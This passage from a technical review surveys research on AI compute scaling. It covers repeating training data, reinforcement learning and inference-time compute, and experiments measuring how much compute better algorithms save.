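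One option is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through the data were nearly as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

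D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With three repetitions, the text is as useful as about 3.7 times as much unique text. The figure would be 4 if repeated tokens were as useful as new ones. More repetitions can't raise it above about 16.

The formula underestimates the loss from long runs because it doesn't account for harm from repetition. In the experiments, the loss of some models began to rise after many passes because they were memorising the text. Kim and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

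This is an exception to the fixed-methods reading, because more compute can make the model worse if both the recipe and the data stay fixed. But Kim and colleagues solved the problem fairly simply, by using up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. With this and other settings tuned for each size, larger models did better again. The reducible loss fell almost in proportion to 1/N, much faster than in Hoffmann's formula, but the total loss could not fall below 3.43 however large the model.

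They lowered the minimum achievable loss further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a technique called ensembling. They estimate that with unlimited compute, ensembling would reduce the loss to 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe, which would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That figure extrapolates to infinitely many infinitely large models, but an actual ensemble of five models already matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The final model doesn't have to take a lot of compute to run, because distilling eight models into one preserved 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

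Later work has found more ways to use compute in place of text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, used small runs to predict the right settings for budgets up to 12 times larger. With 100 million tokens, models trained with earlier recipes could get worse as compute grew, while models trained with the new recipe kept improving. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained the model on text with some words randomly hidden. This took extra compute and helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

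Xu and colleagues also show that a poorly tuned baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) had reported an advantage for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage with ordinary weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the standard model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the standard model's was 3.42, so most of the original gap came from the standard model's settings.

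Compute can therefore replace some data, but only in large amounts. In one of Muennighoff's experiments, getting the most out of 100 million tokens took about 7,000 times the compute of an efficient single pass. All the recent studies are also far smaller than real training runs. Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. Kim and colleagues found similar gains when they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging, but nobody has published a test with trillions.

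### Whether lower loss makes a model more useful

All of these results concern loss, which is not what customers pay for. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. It averages over every token, including many that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Some qualities don't improve at all as loss falls. For example, Chinchilla's lower loss did not reduce how much toxic text it produced.

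But models with lower loss do better on most capability tests. Kim and colleagues chose their best recipes by loss alone and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project. Their best ensemble beat their best model without the stronger weight decay by an average of 9% on three tests. The size of the benefit is harder to predict. When Xu and colleagues reduced the loss of their largest model by only 0.03, its score rose by 10.2 points on a reading test and 2.2 points on a science test. Two of the eight measures didn't improve.

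A small fall in loss could also be worth more than it looks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that slight gains in accuracy add up over long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, one mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but would give it the same chance of completing a task ten times as long, with 693 steps.

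Compute still has diminishing returns under this formula. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. If the error rate fell as slowly as the reducible loss, each doubling would take about 49 times the compute. But a buyer may care much more about doubling the length of task than about reducing the loss from 1.97 to 1.90.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models consistently lasted longer, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, though the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four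 sizes per model family. They acknowledge that doing well on this task is necessary but far from sufficient for long real-world work.

The experiment also contradicted the assumption that mistakes are independent. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later turns, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have the problem.

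## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning and inference

Sinha and colleagues' last result suggests that compute used after pretraining can sometimes fix problems that a larger model can't. Developers have quickly increased the amount they use. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The fixed-methods reading therefore has to hold for the stages after pretraining too, where the experiments are newer and noisier.

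### Attempts, scores and updates

In the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues, each round of reinforcement learning starts with 48 mathematics problems. The model makes 16 attempts at each one, reasoning for up to 12,288 tokens and then giving a solution of up to 2,048. A program scores each attempt by checking its answer. The training software subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

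Reinforcement learning needs about 8N FLOP per token by the same accounting as the 6ND rule (2N to generate the token and 6N to learn from it), which isn't much more than the 6N needed for pretraining. But it provides far less feedback per token. One round can use 11 million tokens and produce only 768 scores.

Scoring takes almost no computing power when a program can compare the answer with a known one, but some developers use a second model to score each step of the reasoning. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. With simple scoring rules, the runs with the best training scores used about 72% of the budget for updates. With a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, this fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring model used some of the budget. However, the best accuracy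 under each scoring system ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test questions, a difference within sampling error.

Once the model is in use, it can use compute to write a single long chain of reasoning, or to generate many separate answers and choose among them by vote or with a scoring model (a verifier). It can also use compute for search, where the verifier rates partial solutions and the model continues only the promising ones. An answer with 30 times as many tokens costs roughly 30 times as much.

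### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They tracked how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had held back from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

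This curve levels off quickly, unlike the power law for pretraining. B was about 2 for the team's best recipe in one set of runs. At that value, a model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice the midpoint compute and 94% by four times. After that, training the same model further on the same problems with the same recipe adds almost nothing. The fixed-methods reading holds only up to this point, unless the developer also uses compute to raise the ceiling.

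Khatri and colleagues tried many changes to see which would do that:

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts continuously instead of in separate batches | About the same | Much faster |
| A different formula for turning scores into updates | Much higher | Faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 0.61 instead of 0.52 | No clear gain |
| More problems per update | Higher | Slower at first |
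| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Overtook the smaller one with a sixth of its training |

The last three changes all use more compute per update. The larger model, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, needed much less reinforcement learning to overtake the smaller one, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain it. The new formula and the more precise arithmetic add very little compute, so better methods can also raise the performance ceiling.

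The distinction between ceiling and speed is less firm than the table suggests, because a choice that limits a poor recipe can make little difference to a good one. The team combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these variants reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For example, restoring the old update formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Under ScaleRL, the extra precision hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger one.

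Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. A developer who has only enough computing power for short runs might pick the wrong method, although fitting a curve to the early results reduces this risk.

### What pretraining contributes

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found a similar limit in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models. With a larger computing budget, it helped to have the model make more attempts at each problem, but only up to a point. In one test, 2,048 attempts per problem did no better than 512. The extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems. They were needed to find any correct solution to hard ones, which the original model solved at most once in 16 tries. Cheng and colleagues expect this levelling off when the starting model and the set of problems stay fixed.

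Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the starting model as well. They used chess because it made repeating the whole training process at many scales practical. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. They found the same pattern when they tested a language model with 1 billion parameters at 14 points during its pretraining, which was mostly on mathematical text.

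Pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model used compute inefficiently.

These experiments are also relevant to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose its existing good answers more often. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning greatly improved the success rate on the first try. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 tries would succeed. More pretraining often raised that chance more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had rated below 5%, which looks like learning something new, but it also made wrong moves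 more likely. Both sides are partly right, and how far each is right depends on how hard the problems are.

Reinforcement learning also scales predictably in some settings outside language. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch in two game environments. They compared agents' scores on the same levels and converted the results into Elo ratings. Ten times the compute raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Results from small runs predicted those of runs up to 100 times larger, and the largest agent set a record in Craftax.

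But this depended on the measure, because the ordinary game score was much harder to extrapolate. In Craftax, the best model size also shrank as compute grew over part of the range. Zheng and colleagues argue that not every environment will have a scaling law, so success in mathematics and games doesn't guarantee similar gains from compute in tasks such as running a business, where performance is harder to measure.

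### Trading model size for inference

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, a hundred tries raise the chance of at least one success to 63%. If p is 0.01%, they raise it only to 1%. If p is 90%, two tries are enough for 99%, and the other 98 add almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same three regimes and concludes that extra inference compute helps most when the model is competent at the task but not yet reliable. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer, which is easy when the answer is a program with tests but often hard when it is an essay.

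*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of whether more compute at inference can make up for a smaller model. The experiment used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition problems from high-school mathematics, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 tries. Repeatedly revising an answer often worked best on easier problems, while harder ones benefited more from separate attempts or search. With about a quarter of the compute, choosing the method by difficulty performed as well as the usual approach of picking the best of many separate answers. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, a large amount in this experiment.

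They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once, giving both the same total compute. Suppose both train on X tokens and the large model produces Y tokens over its lifetime. The large model takes 14 times as much compute to train and 14 times as much per token to run. If the small model's developer puts all of the savings into inference, the number of tokens it can spend for each token from the large model is:

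14 + 39 × X/Y

The 39 is 13 times 3, because the large model takes 13 more units of compute to train and training takes three times as many FLOP per token as inference. If people use the large model for a tenth as many tokens as it was trained on, the small model can generate 404 tokens for each one from the large model. The figure is 53 if usage equals the number of training tokens, and about 18 if usage is ten times that number. So the trade is most attractive for models that people use relatively little.

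The small model did better on easy and intermediate problems, and on some hard ones when expected use was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little and pretraining was the better use of compute. This fits the formula for repeated tries, since a model that has almost no chance of succeeding on each try gains little from more tries.

Later work produced more dramatic examples, but this limit remained. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. The best method depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models on four reasoning datasets and likewise found that no method was always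 best. With the best method for each type of model, though, performance kept rising with the compute budget. Outside mathematics, *PROMISE* (2026) reports that a recommendation system gained more from extra search than from a larger model at the same inference compute.

A developer who expects to sample many answers can plan for it during pretraining. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose model size, training data and number of samples together. A model with 1 billion parameters can make 70 attempts at a question with the compute that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla uses for one. They concluded that developers should train much smaller models on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla's 20 tokens. The models they trained this way did better than models trained at the Chinchilla ratio. All of their models had fewer than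 1 billion parameters and their tasks were simple, so the recommendation is much less certain for frontier models.

### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford has argued that these new uses of compute are much less efficient than pretraining was. Part of his case, set out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), is about how much information the model gets to learn from. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For tasks that take a person more than an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt might need a million tokens.

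He admits these are only upper limits on what a model can learn. Scores for partial success could carry more information, and knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of an online comment. He suspects the main drawback is a loss of breadth, because reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers train and does less for others.

The argument about information also doesn't show that returns diminish faster. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times as much compute, its curve would start later but have the same slope. The slope would be worse only if information per FLOP kept falling as training grew. That could happen if developers move to longer and longer tasks, as Ord expects.

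Ord presents his evidence about the slope in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). OpenAI released its o1 model with two graphs of its scores on a mathematics competition. By his reading, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first on a logarithmic scale, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A graph for o3 roughly fits this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

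Ord also thinks most of the initial benefit came from letting models reason for longer. In one example, reinforcement learning improved the score somewhat at the same length of reasoning, but a much larger gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Training is a one-time cost, but the developer pays for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Reinforcement learning was still worth scaling up at first because developers used so little of it that large increases barely changed total training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. xAI suggested at Grok 4's launch that its reinforcement learning had reached the same scale as its pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4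 would need a million times more reinforcement learning, which is far more than any developer could run.

That last number combines several rough estimates, including one that 100 times the training compute is worth 1,000 times the inference. It has much weaker support than the point that developers can't keep increasing reinforcement learning tenfold once it dominates their training budget. Ord also worried that developers may be losing their ability to turn compute into intelligence, but there he was also assuming that progress from pretraining had stalled. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is evidence against that assumption.

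### How long the inference cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and adds that this lets them do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference. But it disputes the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes are based on a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

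The slope also depends on the method. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as an older recipe in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. In their formula with B at 2, going from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. This isn't directly comparable with Ord's estimate, since their model was small, had a low ceiling and was tested on problems much like those it trained on. But the result makes it hard to treat the figure of 10,000 as a fixed property of reinforcement learning.

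Epoch AI's other reply is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of this decline may reflect smaller models that do better on benchmarks than in real work.

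Falling prices help someone who can wait a year, but not a developer who wants the best model now, because each new frontier model may be expensive at first. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell rapidly, but that record scores often depended on more expensive models.

But inference spending can rise without models becoming less efficient, because larger tasks use more compute, just as a person costs more to employ for a week than for an hour. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. It finds that this share hasn't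 risen as models have improved. If that is right, longer tasks explain much of the growth in inference spending, and Ord's concern is less urgent than the total suggests.

### Pretraining compute and total compute

Reinforcement learning and inference both weaken the link between pretraining compute and capability. Some GPT and Claude models have become more capable at about the same pretraining loss, and a small model given enough attempts can beat a much larger one on problems it can sometimes solve. If the question is which developers will lead, this is one more reason to compare them by their total compute.

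Developers with less total compute gain less from these methods. Snell and colleagues found that a small model outperformed a larger one with the same total compute by using dozens or hundreds of times as many tokens per question. They expected that, in the long term, developers would spend fewer FLOP on pretraining and more on inference. A developer with a large budget can also pretrain a better starting model, and Shen and colleagues found that such models gained more from each further increase in reinforcement learning.

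If the question is about total compute use, the important difference is that inference compute grows with every user and task, while a training run ends. Epoch AI thinks a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that must keep track of a lot of text as they work.

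## Experiments that measure how much compute better algorithms save

The experiments on pretraining and reinforcement learning mostly kept the method fixed and varied the compute. To find out how much compute a better method saves, researchers instead choose a level of performance and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it. They use two main designs.

In one design, researchers choose the score of a well-known old model, train newer models until they match it, and count the FLOP each one took. This gives the total saving but doesn't show which ideas produced it, and it applies only to a level of performance that developers have long passed. In the other design, called ablation, researchers replace one part of a modern training recipe with its older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. This shows what each idea contributes, but only for the ideas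 someone thought to test.

### Retraining to an old standard

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports the compute needed to train a series of image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much calculation. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

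The result depends on fairly minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and counting only those would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. A smoother learning-rate schedule often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, even though it hardly changed their final accuracy. Savings grew faster in some other areas. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reports that the transformer, then a new kind of language model, beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute.

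A more recent comparison comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026. It describes a small model called nanochat that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train and GPT-2 cost about 600 times as much, a ratio that is easy to check. The post's author, who claims no expertise in the subject, guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8.

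### Removing innovations one at a time

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, from a statistical analysis of hundreds of language models, that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the algorithms responsible for that gain.

They began with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

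| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs to each layer instead of the outputs | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

The gains were even smaller in combination. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts that the modern recipe would be 21.7 times as efficient as the old one. When the researchers compared the two complete recipes, the modern one was only 7.9 times as efficient. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform far worse there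 than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this scale, so the team took estimates from other studies: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenisers. Multiplied together, these come to a little under 10. Combining them with the measured factor of 7.9 gives about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

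### Comparing LSTMs and transformers at several scales

The ablations covered only one small scale, so they would miss any advantage that grows with compute. To look for such an advantage, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a power law to the reducible loss, which is the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9.

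The modern transformer's reducible loss fell with compute C as C^−0.093, and the LSTM's as C^−0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A transformer trained without four of the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so those improvements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale.

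All these exponents are lower than those from the Chinchilla experiments, which used different text and a different tokeniser. The gap between the two designs matters more here than the exact exponents.

The second scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's split between model size and data to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct and used it to work out how much compute a developer would have wasted by following Kaplan's advice. This assumes that developers followed that advice, which is unclear for many models. The calculation also uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

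The team then extended all of these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain over an LSTM | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the extrapolated gain on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold gain that the researchers set out to explain is still 6.5 times larger than the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, they estimate that all the algorithmic progress amounts to perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would give.

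When an algorithm's gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and invents nothing new, its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The steady algorithmic progress recorded in a statistical study may therefore reflect growth in compute.

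### Why a scale-dependent method makes compute more valuable

An example with round numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a new method's loss exponent is 1.2 times the old one's, and that both methods reach the same reducible loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the new method uses compute C, the old method needs the following amount to match it:

C_old = 10¹⁸ × (C/10¹⁸)^1.2

Dividing this by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

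C_old/C = (C/10¹⁸)^0.2

The gain grows with compute (C) as C^0.2, from 1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 4 at 10²¹ and about 16 at 10²⁴. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew faster, with an exponent about 1.4 times as large.

The gain at compute C depends on whether C is the old method's compute or the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's. Under their definition, the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is 10, because the new method can match an old-method run of that size with 10²³ FLOP.

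A developer who only wanted the old performance could now use a tenth of the compute. But the new method also increases how much any further compute improves performance. Raising the exponent from the re-fit of the Chinchilla data by a factor of 1.2 means that halving the reducible loss takes about 26 times as much compute instead of 49 times.

A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP has a thousandfold lead over one with 10²¹. Once both adopt the new method, that lead is equivalent to about a 4,000-fold lead under the old one. This favours the leadership reading even if everyone has access to the same algorithms.

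Below 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method is worse than the old one. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the old method could match it with a quarter of the compute, and a researcher who could run only small experiments would probably abandon the new method. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, which is one reason scale dependence matters for predictions about automated AI research. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, adds that such methods become easier to find as compute grows. At today's scale, even a badly implemented transformer would be obviously better than an LSTM.

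### Savings at small scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already drawn much the same distinction, between compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, and they class both as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples each gave a gain of less than 2 times.

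They then tested several innovations on language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Innovation | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

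Multi-query attention and sparse attention are designed to reduce the resources that the attention mechanism uses. They made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one, which is consistent with the idea that they need scale to help. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that chips spend less time moving data. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the FLOP used.

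Sanderson and colleagues' experiment only partly supports their conclusion that some innovations help at any scale and that language models could therefore keep improving even if compute were frozen. The combined gain from the "independent" innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to show whether it would keep falling. Training also stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full run would take about 600,000. One result is inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so its gain should be at least 1, but the reported gain is lower.

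Public speed contests demonstrate more impressively what small-scale research can do. *Aster* (2026) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a language model to a loss below 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The original program took 45 minutes. By February 2026, the record was 95.2 seconds, about 28 times faster on the same hardware.

This contest measures time, so some of the gain came from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer FLOP. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the change behind each of the early records. Over the first ten records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes. Better tuning, a new optimiser and changes to the architecture cut the time by a factor of about 4.3, while parallelisation, newer software and less precise arithmetic cut it by a factor of about 1.3.

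A factor of 4.3 is large compared with the gain of less than 10 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the whole modern recipe over an LSTM. It suggests that small-scale efficiency was still improving after their study period ended in 2023. But entrants tune everything for one dataset and one target, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks or scales. Muon, the new optimiser, did carry over, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 model later used it.

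Contests can also stop being able to measure further improvement. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that learn from relational databases, in which the record fell from over 41 minutes to about 5, an 8.11-fold improvement. The winning model had already passed the target at its first scheduled check, and checking took longer than training. The paper warns that successive records aren't controlled comparisons.

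### The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues left out

The main objection to Gundlach and colleagues' work is that they tested few innovations. They ablated five kinds of component and took the rest from the literature, and they left out later architectures, recent work on data and nearly everything that happens after pretraining. In Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho also criticises them for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho led the study that produced the 22,000 figure, but he still thinks scale dependence explains an important part of that figure.

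Missing innovations are unlikely to overturn the main result for the years up to 2023. Even if the unexplained factor of 6.5 came entirely from innovations that help equally at every scale, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for about 72% of the factor of 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is a bigger problem. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be from 485 to about 36,000. At the low end, the two changes would explain only about half of the 22,000. Better settings for LSTMs could also narrow the gap, because there is little published research on how to scale them. Better settings almost closed the gap between stochastic gradient descent and Adam for training transformers, though researchers had long believed that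 stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse.

The objection is much stronger if we use these results to predict progress after 2023. For example, Gundlach and colleagues give mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰. Although their estimates differ, both studies find that the gain grows with compute. This contradicts the earlier evidence, cited by Hoffmann and colleagues, that the advantage shrinks in very large models. If the newer studies are right, Gundlach and colleagues have understated the importance of scale.

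Better data may work in the opposite direction. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, the separate gains overstate the combined one.

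Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper's claim that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. The large gain that Patel and Han measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP might therefore be much smaller in a frontier training run. An innovation that matters less at larger scale helps developers with little compute more than it helps the leaders, so it would narrow the leaders' advantage.

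They also argue that compute-equivalent gain misses the main benefit of better model recipes, which was making larger amounts of compute usable. Very large runs can fail because training becomes unstable or the chips run out of memory. A change that prevents this may save almost no compute in a small test, but without it the developer couldn't use the extra compute.

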